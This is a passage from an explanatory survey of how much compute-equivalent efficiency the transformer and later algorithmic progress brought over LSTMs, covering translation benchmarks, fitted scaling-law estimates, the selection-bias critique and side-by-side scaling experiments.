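|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 7.0 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 6.1 |
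| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.9 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 6.5 |
| MoE | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 6.1 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 5.2 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 55 | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 48 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 23 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 52 |

Most of the difference comes from ensembles. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, as AlexNet's winning entry did. The ensembles here used about eight times as much compute as a single network and added between 0.8 and 1.7 points. The transformer's gain is a factor of 3 to 7 against single networks and 23 to 55 against ensembles. The estimate of 20 to 50 uses ensembles as the baseline in both languages.

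Comparing the transformer with ensembles probably inflates its gain, because averaging eight networks was an inefficient use of compute. The single MoE network came within 0.33 points of the best ensemble on English-to-German translation with about a quarter of the compute. There is still a case for using ensembles as the baseline, since they held the records and researchers of the time did use their compute this way.

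The French comparison is also less reliable because Vaswani and colleagues list the big transformer's score as 41.8 in their results table but 41.0 in their text. If 41.0 is right, the transformer scored slightly below both French ensembles, and the 52-fold figure isn't for equal performance. The transformer would still have beaten every individual network.

The single-network gains are lower bounds, because the transformers scored higher than the systems they are compared with. The true gains depend on how much more compute the old systems would have needed to match those scores. If averaging more networks had been the only way to improve ConvS2S, and each eightfold increase in compute had kept adding 1.2 points in German, ConvS2S would have needed about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to match the base transformer, which would make it about a 120-fold gain. If a larger or better-trained single network could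 have matched it, the gain would be far smaller.

Some calculations avoid this problem by dividing each score by the compute used to reach it, but the result is misleading because translation scores rise more slowly as compute increases. In German, the big transformer used seven times the compute of the base model and scored only 1.1 points more. The base model is therefore almost seven times as efficient in points per operation, although the two have the same architecture. The ratio also varies widely with the models compared. The big transformer is only 0.95 times as efficient as the single MoE network in German, while the base transformer is 336 times as efficient as the ConvS2S ensemble in French, despite translating worse.

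A more careful variant counts only the points gained from extra compute. It compares the step from the base to the big transformer with the step from a single older network to an ensemble. This allows for diminishing returns, but it gives a factor of about 3 to 5 in German and 110 to 240 in French. The two steps also use compute differently, since the first makes one network larger and the second averages several.

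The results differ so much between the languages partly because the French task has 36 million sentence pairs for training and the German task has 4.5 million. Developers of the older systems used 6 to 16 times more compute for French than for German, but Vaswani and colleagues trained each transformer with the same amount in both languages. The base model therefore beat every earlier system in German and lost to every one in French. It had more room to improve in French, so moving to the big model added 3.7 points there, compared with 1.1 in German, which makes the transformer's gain from extra compute look enormous.

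Only the figures in the table compare systems at roughly equal or better performance. They support a gain of at least 3 to 7 times over single networks of the time, but they don't set an upper limit.

### An LSTM with the transformer's training methods

The compute figures in the table are estimates based on training time, not counts of operations. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimate of the speed each type of GPU could sustain. For the base transformer, 12 hours on eight GPUs at 9.5 × 10¹² operations a second makes 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The estimated speed depends on the type of GPU but not on the architecture. If an LSTM leaves part of a chip idle because it must process words in order, the idle time counts as compute, and the transformer's advantage in speed looks like a saving in operations.

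Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, did count operations, and they also separated the architecture from the methods that came with it. They started from GNMT and added techniques from newer systems. These included layer normalization, which steadies the values inside the network, and label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. They also replaced GNMT's single attention mechanism with several in parallel, as in the transformer. The new model, RNMT+, still used LSTMs to process the text. They trained it and the big transformer on the same data with the same software:

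| | Big transformer | RNMT+ |
|---|---|---|
| French score | 40.73 | 41.00 |
| German score | 27.94 | 28.49 |
| Operations per sentence pair, forward pass | 31.2 billion | 28.1 billion |
| Epochs, French | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Epochs, German | 26.9 | 24.6 |
| GPUs | 16 | 32 |
| Training time, French | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Training time, German | 48 hours | 40 hours |

Measured as operations times epochs, the LSTM model's compute was about 8 percent lower than the transformer's in French and 18 percent lower in German, and the LSTM model scored slightly higher in both. On this evidence, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over a well-trained LSTM system was about 1, or a little less. The transformer used less GPU time, about half as much in French and 40 percent less in German, because the LSTM model ran more slowly on each chip.

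Chen and colleagues' test is the best evidence in translation on what the architecture itself contributed. It suggests that much of the transformer's apparent gain over GNMT came from the training recipe and from better use of attention. The transformer still mattered, because several of the borrowed techniques reached the LSTM only because the transformer had shown their value. Chen and colleagues call such techniques a major, though implicit, contribution of the papers that introduce new architectures. Their test also covers only one size of model and mostly short texts, which tend to understate the transformer's advantage.

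### Performance the old systems never reached

Matched results can measure progress only up to the old system's best score. The big transformer's 28.4 in German was a new record, and no run of an older system shows how much compute that score would have taken without the transformer. Hernandez and Brown suspect that most progress goes beyond what older systems achieved in this way, and that the first system to reach a new ability often saves more compute than all the refinements after it. They suggest, for example, that DQN, a 2013 program that learned Atari games, might have needed 1,000 times as much compute or more to play Go as well as AlphaGo. That is a guess, and a matched comparison couldn't confirm it unless someone did the larger run.

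The method also gives little evidence about other scales. Hernandez and Brown repeated their image comparison at ResNet-50's accuracy, 92.9 percent, and found a tenfold gain in about four years, with the required compute halving every 17 months. That is close to the 16 months in their original comparison, which is some reason to think that the pace didn't depend much on the accuracy target. But the tenfold figure is uncertain, because the two compute totals that OpenAI lists for the comparison differ by a factor of 23.

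Hernandez and Brown also applied the AlexNet result to the largest AI systems of 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, and image classifiers had become 25 times more efficient by 2018, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. This assumes that a saving measured on small image classifiers also held for game-playing and language systems trained with far more compute. They call the estimate speculative and think 25 is probably too low, partly because of the 61-fold gain in translation. That gain is weak support because it comes from an ensemble and combines three years of changes. Ho and colleagues later used a statistical model to estimate the transformer's gain in language models at 7.2-fold, which is closer to the translation results for single networks than to those for ensembles.

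## Statistical estimates from hundreds of published language models

The matched comparisons in images and translation each use two models, while a statistical estimate uses hundreds. Researchers fit one formula to results published over many years. It predicts performance from compute or model size, data and publication date, and the date term gives the rate of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu first did this for image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues adapted the approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the 7.2-fold estimate for the transformer. Neither study includes systems newer than 2023, so the results don't cover current models.

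### The method on image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu collected more than 100 published ImageNet results with the accuracy, training compute, number of training images and year of each model. Their formula combines a term for compute with a term for data. The compute term is

constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

A year of progress adds 0.159 and multiplying the compute by 2.7 adds 0.154, so the year has a slightly larger effect. Progress equivalent to doubling the compute takes ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about eight months. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the data gave an average of nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months.

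That is faster than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown found by matching AlexNet, partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted formula gives a halving time of 7.7 months for models whose first guess is right 60 percent of the time, 6.7 months at 80 percent and 0.7 months at 88 percent. The old methods would have needed more compute to reach a harder target, so progress appears faster when the target is harder.

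They also used Shapley values to divide the improvement among algorithms, compute and data. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. Algorithms account for 65 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but 42 percent from AlexNet to ViT-e, a later and much larger network.

The formula assumes the same rate of progress every year. Fitting a separate value for each year could have shown jumps, but there were too few results for that, and most came from the later years. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against concluding that the pace was constant. The same warning applies to the language model study, which also assumes a smooth trend.

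### A scaling law with a yearly term

Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 of the models themselves. About 231 models had the test score, publication date, parameter count and training set size that the formula needs. The scores are for three standard collections of English text, Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. Papers usually report them as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 20 is a loss of 3.0. The main analysis uses at most three models from each paper, because results from the same paper tend to be similar.

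The starting point is the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Ho and colleagues replaced the parameters N and the data D with effective amounts that grow exponentially:

N_eff = N · e^(g_N · t)

D_eff = D · e^(g_D · t)

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which better methods make parameters and data more useful. A and B differ between the three test collections, but the exponents and growth rates are the same for all three. The formula has no term for irreducible loss because the data were too noisy to estimate one. Compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates.

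The fitted exponents are 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data. The growth rates are 0.06 a year for parameters and 0.90 a year for data. They sum to 0.96, so effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year and doubles every 8.7 months. Over 100 resamples, the median doubling time was 8.4 months.

The data are too weak to support this fit's apparent result that nearly all progress came from better use of data. Neither growth rate is reliably different from zero, and resamples that raise one lower the other. Only their sum is reasonably stable. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, later wrote in a newsletter for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the progress to better use of parameters instead.

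Ho and colleagues chose this formula from about 90 variants. They fitted each variant to all the models except one, predicted the score of the missing model, and repeated this for every model. Several variants predicted about equally well, and the published uncertainty depends on whether it includes the disagreement among them:

| Version of the study | Formulas used | Halving time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
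| 2024 preprint | Preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) |
| 2024 preprint | Ten best variants | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months (95%) |
| NeurIPS conference version | Preferred formula | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months (90%) |
| NeurIPS conference version | All variants compared | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months (95%) |

The abstracts of the preprint and the NeurIPS version both give about 8 months, but the preprint reports a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months and the NeurIPS version a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. The latter range matches the last row of the table, which the main text of the NeurIPS version labels as a 95 percent interval. As annual gains, the ranges are 1.8- to 5.3-fold in the preprint and 1.5- to 64-fold in the NeurIPS version. The wider range is fairer because nobody knows which formula is right.

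### The 22,000-fold total

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. This figure extrapolates from a halving every 7.5 months in the compute needed for a given performance. Nine years contain 14.4 such halvings, and 2 to the power of 14.4 is about 22,000. The preferred formula's halving time of 8.4 months would give only about 7,400, and the ends of its 95 percent interval would give about 190 and 17 million.

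No pair of models in the data shows a saving of 10,000-fold, let alone 22,000-fold. To observe one, someone would have had to train a 2014 design with thousands of times more compute than researchers used at the time, or match an old model's performance with a tiny new model. Ho and colleagues say their work gives no compelling evidence that tiny new models could do this, because some recent methods may bring little benefit at small scale.

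The researchers made some direct comparisons over shorter periods. The compute needed to match the performance of Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher, three well-known language models from 2019 to 2021, halved every 15, 6 and 7 months, respectively. The savings ranged from 5- to 100-fold. These comparisons support a pace of several-fold a year from 2019 to 2023, but not a 22,000-fold total over nine years.

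### The transformer's share

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain by multiplying the predicted loss by a fitted constant for transformers. The data included 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs. In the best fit, the constant lowered the predicted loss by 4.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 3.0 to 7.0 percent. This reduction applies to the whole loss because the formula has no term for irreducible loss.

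Converting the reduction into compute requires the scaling exponent. When N and D grow in the best proportion, the loss in this formula is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power αβ/(α + β), which is about 0.025 with the fitted values. An older architecture would then need 0.954^(−1/0.025), or about 6.6, times as much compute to match a transformer. Ho and colleagues calculated the gain numerically on 100 resamples and got a median of 7.2-fold, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The conference version has a 5.4 percent reduction and a 9.6-fold gain, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 34.5.

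The interval extends so far upward because the exponent is small. With an exponent of 0.025, a 3 percent reduction corresponds to a 3.4-fold gain and a 7 percent reduction to an 18-fold gain. The central estimate is just as sensitive to the exponent. With Kaplan and colleagues' value of about 0.05, a 4.6 percent reduction corresponds to only a 2.6-fold gain.

Ho and colleagues equate the 7.2-fold gain with almost two years of progress. In the fitted formula, an ordinary year of progress lowers the loss by about 2.5 percent, so the transformer's 4.6 percent reduction is worth a little under two years. This figure is less sensitive to the exponent than the gain is, because the exponent converts both reductions into compute and an error in it largely cancels out. At the central estimate of the pace of progress, the interval for the gain corresponds to 1.2 to 3.9 years, which is large for one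 change but well below ten years.

The estimate may also include other changes that arrived at about the same time, such as the switch from whole words to pieces of words as tokens. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which this switch alone lowered an LSTM's perplexity by about 30 percent. At a starting perplexity of 20, that is a 12 percent lower loss, much more than the 4.6 percent they attribute to the transformer. Adjusting for vocabulary size barely changed their overall halving time, at 8.0 months, but that check doesn't cover the transformer's gain. Giving models more text to read at once is another possible source of error. By a rough calculation, it reduced loss each year by 10 to 60 percent as much as algorithms did. Ho and colleagues recommend experiments to measure individual innovations.

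Most of the improvement in the first transformers came from their larger size. The Shapley calculation attributes 79 percent of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer to having more parameters and 21 percent to better algorithms.

### Why the estimated gain hardly grows with compute

Multiplying the loss by a constant makes the curves for transformers and older networks nearly parallel on logarithmic scales, so the gain is nearly the same at every amount of compute. Ho and colleagues report a gain of 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵, a rise of 9 percent over a thousandfold increase in compute. The gain between two methods with scaling exponents of 0.04 and 0.05 would increase fourfold over the same range. Even the 9 percent rise can't come from the transformer term, which is constant. The near-constant gain is built into the formula, so it isn't evidence that the transformer's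 advantage is the same at every scale.

Ho and colleagues also tried formulas without this restriction. One gave transformers their own exponents, and another let the exponents change over time alongside the usual yearly progress. Both predicted the missing models about as well as the preferred formula, with average squared errors of 0.0501 and 0.0486, against 0.0486. In the second formula, changes in the exponents contributed little to progress. A third formula, in which all progress came from changing exponents, did about as badly as one with no progress. Ho and colleagues concluded that changes in the exponents had been negligible.

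The data are poorly suited to settling this. About 80 percent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over much of that range, the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann and colleagues have similar slopes despite very different exponents. If the data can hardly distinguish those two laws, they are unlikely to reveal a modest difference between transformers and LSTMs.

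*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that capital and labor don't explain. The residual for AI is the improvement that more compute doesn't explain. The paper argues that a formula that ignores scale is misspecified because past algorithmic progress mostly favored large training runs. If so, part of the estimated yearly algorithmic progress reflects growing compute budgets. The direct evidence comes from experiments that train LSTMs and transformers at several scales.

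### A test for a change of pace

Ho and colleagues also tested whether progress sped up or slowed down. They fitted one rate before a cut-off date and another after it, trying cut-offs at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The median estimated rate was higher after every cut-off, but the difference was usually slight and was very pronounced only for 2017.

The apparent speedup with a 2017 cut-off may not reflect a step change from the transformer, which appeared in the middle of that year. A lasting change of pace should also show up clearly with a cut-off in 2016 or 2018, because most models would still be on the same side of it. The data are also sparse before 2017, so the estimate of the earlier rate depends on few models. Ho and colleagues find no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but they also say the test is too weak to rule out a smaller one.

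The test is also limited as evidence about step changes because it checks for a change in the rate of progress, not a single jump. If the transformer had brought two years of progress at once and the old pace had then resumed, the rates before and after could be the same. Ho and colleagues also fitted the formula to the other architectures alone, which might have shown how fast the field was moving without the transformer. The estimated halving time was 8.8 months, but the 95 percent interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that methods were getting worse, so this result provides almost no information about the pace.

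### Bias from differences between laboratories

The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this assumption can make the estimated rate badly wrong. Laboratories' methods differ in quality, and each laboratory decides how much data and compute to use after seeing how well its methods work in small experiments. If the quality of a laboratory's methods is correlated with the size of its training runs, the estimate mixes the effects of the two.

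To see how large the error can be, suppose loss is proportional to effective data to the power −0.1, and better methods double the value of each training token every year. One laboratory trains on four times as much text as another. An analyst knows the losses and the amounts of text, but not the quality of the methods.

| Methods of the laboratory with more text | Its loss, compared with the other's | Exponent the analyst infers | Annual progress the analyst infers |
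|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as good | 19% lower | 0.15 | 1.6-fold |
| Equally good | 13% lower | 0.10 | 2-fold |
| Half as good | 7% lower | 0.05 | 4-fold |

In all three cases, the loss falls by 7 percent a year if the amount of text is held fixed. In the last case, the analyst has seen that four times as much text lowers the loss by 7 percent, and so concludes that a year of progress is worth a fourfold increase in data, when it is actually worth a twofold increase.

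Whitfill proves that the estimates generally understate progress if the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, and overstate it if those laboratories use less. Either is plausible, since a well-organized company might be good at both collecting data and improving algorithms, but a company with better methods might also need less data to release the leading product.

Whitfill roughly gauges the size of the error by comparing exponents. Experiments that keep the methods fixed give a data exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly fall in loss divided by this exponent, so the rate could be about nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months, and effective compute would grow by about 12 percent a year.

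Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and ninefold is probably too large a correction. The exponent of 0.37 comes from a scaling law with an irreducible loss, or floor, while the exponent of 0.04 comes from a formula without one. An exponent that describes only the loss above a floor is larger. Ho and colleagues repeated their fit with a floor and got similar exponents, but the fitted floor was close to zero, so this check is inconclusive. They attribute the difference in exponents to the limited range of compute in their data.

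Whitfill also ran a simulation with the dataset sizes and dates from the original study and a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The fit gave a rate of 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Later evidence suggests that the differences between developers are large. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability varies by up to 61-fold because of technology specific to each developer. It also finds that improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency by only 7.5-fold, while compute at the frontier grew by a factor of almost 5,000. Differences this large could easily cause the bias Whitfill describes, although they don't show its direction.

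Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, but fixing it changed the numbers only slightly.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most newer estimates are higher than threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score on a test from the difference between the two. This puts all the models on one scale, even those with no tests in common. They then estimated how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability fell. Their main method gives sixfold a year, but two others give 10-fold and 20-fold.

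The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper's author, Aaron Scher, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and drew lines through those that reached a given capability with the least training compute. He estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This includes gains from post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text.

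With so few models on each line, such estimates can be absurd. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to about 240 million-fold a year. Readers who discussed *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong also warned that scores can rise faster than real ability, because developers may tune newer models more closely to the tests and test questions may leak into the training data.

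Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure performance by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. They treat this length as a function of training compute and algorithms, and they assume that spending on compute also produces better algorithms. Epoch AI collected the annual rates from these studies, and Anson Ho added a best guess in 2026:

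| Source | Annual gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, ordinary regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct comparison | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, overall judgment | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
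| Whitfill and colleagues | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The higher figures come from test scores instead of loss and include some of the gains from post-training, which the 2024 study left out, so they don't establish that progress accelerated after 2023. All the ranges also overlap. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses a range of roughly two- to sixfold from a 2024 study.

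Anson Ho also has doubts about the tenfold figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, even though the two are built in fairly similar ways. Ho suspects that much of the difference comes from better data and from methods whose advantage grows with compute.

These newer rates are also the wrong ones for judging the transformer, because post-training and the large-scale production of training data barely existed before it. At tenfold a year, a 7.2-fold gain would equal only 0.9 years of progress. The relevant rate is the one before the transformer, which is still very uncertain because so few of the usable results come from before 2017.

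### Falling prices for using models

Estimates of how fast the price of using a model falls often appear beside these training figures, and the numbers can be similar. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an analysis of the price of reaching a fixed score on science, mathematics and programming tests. For models whose weights anyone can download, it attributes a 1.3-fold annual improvement to cheaper hardware and about a threefold annual improvement to algorithms. The paper treats the match with the threefold training estimate as agreement between the two kinds of measurement.

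The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cost of using a model and the compute needed to train it can change separately. Chinchilla took as much compute to train as Gopher but needs less to use. A developer can also train a small model for longer than is optimal, which raises the training compute needed for a given performance but makes the finished model cheaper to run. Prices also depend on competition and profit margins, which is one reason to look at downloadable models, since many companies can offer the same one. A threefold annual fall in the cost of use therefore can't confirm a threefold annual saving in training compute, and it doesn't show how much the transformer saved.

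## Training LSTMs and transformers side by side at several scales

The statistical estimates couldn't show whether the transformer's advantage grows with compute. A more direct test is to train LSTMs and transformers of several sizes on the same text, plot loss against compute for each, and compare the slopes. Gundlach and colleagues published such a test in November 2025 and revised its figures a year later. They found that the transformer's slope was steeper. Its gain over the LSTM was about 8-fold in very small models, and they extrapolated that it had reached several hundred-fold at 2023 compute budgets.

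### Why reading in order could change the scaling exponent

An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from token to token, a cell state c, which is its memory, and a hidden state h, which is its output. At token t it updates them as follows:

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

Here g is new content. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old content to keep, how much new content to add and how much of the result to pass on. The network computes g and all three gates from the current token and the previous hidden state, h_(t−1). That state depends on the one before it through functions that don't simplify when chained together, so the network has to finish token 99 before it can start on token 100.

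A transformer processes all the tokens in a training passage in parallel and runs only its layers in order, so a 12-layer transformer takes 12 sequential steps whether the passage has 100 tokens or 1,000.

Processing tokens in order makes an LSTM slow, but it adds no operations, so it can't change a compute-equivalent gain by itself. The LSTM's limited memory is a more plausible cause. An LSTM has to fit everything it may need later into c and h, whose size doesn't grow with the passage, while a transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token and can look up any of them. Small models probably improve mostly by learning which words tend to follow each other, and an LSTM's memory is good enough for that. As models get better, more of their remaining errors may depend on details from further back. If so, extra compute helps an LSTM less than it helps a transformer, and the LSTM's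 scaling exponent is smaller. Distance also makes an LSTM harder to train, because a correction at token 100 has to travel back through 95 updates before it can change how the network handles token 5.

An LSTM layer needs fewer multiplications per step than a transformer layer of the same width. According to *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), an LSTM layer with u units needs about 8u², while a transformer layer needs about 12u² + 2nu, where n is the number of positions it can look back on. The 2nu term is small for short passages, but it exceeds 12u² when n is more than six times u.

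### Comparisons from 2017 to 2021

The first evidence suggested that architecture had little effect on scaling exponents. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained LSTMs and recurrent highway networks on increasing amounts of text. The two pass information from step to step quite differently, but the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.0656 for both, so doubling the text lowered it by 4.4 percent. The exponent is for data instead of compute, and both networks are recurrent, so the result doesn't show how a transformer would compare.

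Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers in 2020, using passages of 1,024 tokens. They found that LSTMs fell behind only on later tokens, which fits the memory explanation. But they compared networks with the same number of parameters, and such networks can differ in compute. For example, they also tested a transformer that uses the same parameters repeatedly, and it did slightly better than a standard transformer of equal size but used more compute per parameter.

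Droppo and Elibol's speech study trained LSTMs and transformers on 23,000 hours of voice commands and questions recorded in homes. The networks received 100 snapshots of the sound spectrum per second and learned to predict the ones that follow. The reducible loss fell with compute with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, so halving it took 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a transformer. The LSTMs were better at small sizes.

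With these exponents, a thousandfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the transformer's gain by about 2.9. The same irreducible loss, 0.306, fitted both architectures, which supports the usual assumption that this loss depends on the data and not on the network. The text experiments rely on that assumption because they subtract the same irreducible loss from both architectures.

### How the text experiment worked

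Gundlach and colleagues trained their models on a sample of C4, a large collection of web pages. They used passages of 128 tokens and the GPT-2 tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The networks had eight widths, from 32 to 256 units. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 11.2 million. Each model was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before it reached its most efficient point. The researchers counted the operations with a profiler.

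They trained two kinds of transformer, a "modern" one with components that became common after 2017 and a "retro" one close to the original design of Vaswani and colleagues. The LSTM is a plain type that was available in 2012. It has no attention mechanism, unlike the LSTM translation systems of 2016 to 2018.

Gundlach and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for each of the three designs at four or more sizes, first in coarse steps and then in finer ones. They fitted a trend through the best values and used it to set the learning rate at every size. They gave all three designs the same amount of tuning.

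Most of the LSTM's other settings came from Melis and colleagues' 2017 work on a 10-million-parameter LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues checked two of them. Turning off dropout lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, which makes sense because these models never ran short of text and so had little risk of overfitting. One layer also worked better than two at both the smallest and the largest size, which agrees with Droppo and Elibol's rule of one layer for every 256 units. The LSTM was therefore partly tuned, but much less than transformers, which have had years of work.

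### Replacing one component at a time

Before comparing slopes, Gundlach and colleagues measured the later components of the transformer separately, in tests called ablations. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older alternative, and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

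| Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization after each operation | Normalization before it | 1.87 |
| SGD optimizer | AdamW optimizer | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Layer normalization | RMSNorm, a simpler version | 1.09 |
| Other learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05 |

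The optimizer is the rule for adjusting parameters during training. SGD uses one step size for all parameters, while AdamW adapts the step size for each. Position encoding gives the network information about word order, which attention alone ignores. An activation function, such as the ReLU in AlexNet, is the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input.

All of these gains are below a factor of 2. The individual values are uncertain, since other researchers' figures for rotary encoding range from 1.1 to 1.7. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on the length of the passage.

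The gains also don't multiply. The retro transformer differs from the modern one in four components whose separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. Going from the LSTM to the modern transformer raised efficiency 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing an old component in a modern model to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test would exaggerate the value of the new engine. Similarly, Adam, the basis of AdamW, helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used plain SGD or a simpler adaptive method.

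The two shortfalls are the same shortfall, so the LSTM result adds no evidence that gains combine badly. The retro transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM, and multiplying 6 by 3.55 and by 1.33 gives roughly 21.7 and 7.9 respectively.

Part of the shortfall also comes from mixing two methods of measurement. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted to many runs, while the single-component gains come from individual training curves. Individual curves show a 2.7-fold gain from retro to modern and a 5.9-fold gain from LSTM to modern, which implies a gain of about 2.2-fold from LSTM to retro. Multiplying the separate gains then predicts a total of 7.8-fold, and the measured 5.9 is only a quarter lower. Multiplication does overstate the total, but perhaps by much less than the gap between 21.7 and 7.9 suggests.

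On either basis, the complete change from LSTM to modern transformer improved efficiency less than tenfold at this scale. Ho and colleagues estimated a far larger total gain, 22,000-fold, from algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 (Gundlach and colleagues give the start year as 2012). Other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature add less than another factor of 10. If both the small-scale experiments and the 22,000-fold estimate are roughly right, some gains must grow with compute.

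### Two fitted lines

Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the most efficient points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward. The published fits are

modern transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Of the changes tested across scales, only the move from LSTMs to transformers clearly changed the scaling exponent. The retro transformer's exponent was almost the same as the modern transformer's, and switching the optimizer from SGD to Adam gave a roughly constant gain.

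To find the gain at a given reducible loss r, solve each formula for the compute and divide:

gain = (39.7 / r)^(1/0.067) ÷ (86.2 / r)^(1/0.093)

The table shows the results of applying this at two levels of loss and at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023.

| Point of comparison | Reducible loss | LSTM compute (FLOP) | Transformer compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
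| Total loss of 5.3 | 3.4 | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| Total loss of 4.4 | 2.5 | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 25 |
| LSTM has the 2023 budget | 1.31 | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 365 |
| Transformer has the 2023 budget | 0.76 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²² | 3,600 |

The paper reports 7.9 and 29 for the first two rows. Its published exponents are rounded to two significant digits, which is enough to explain the difference.

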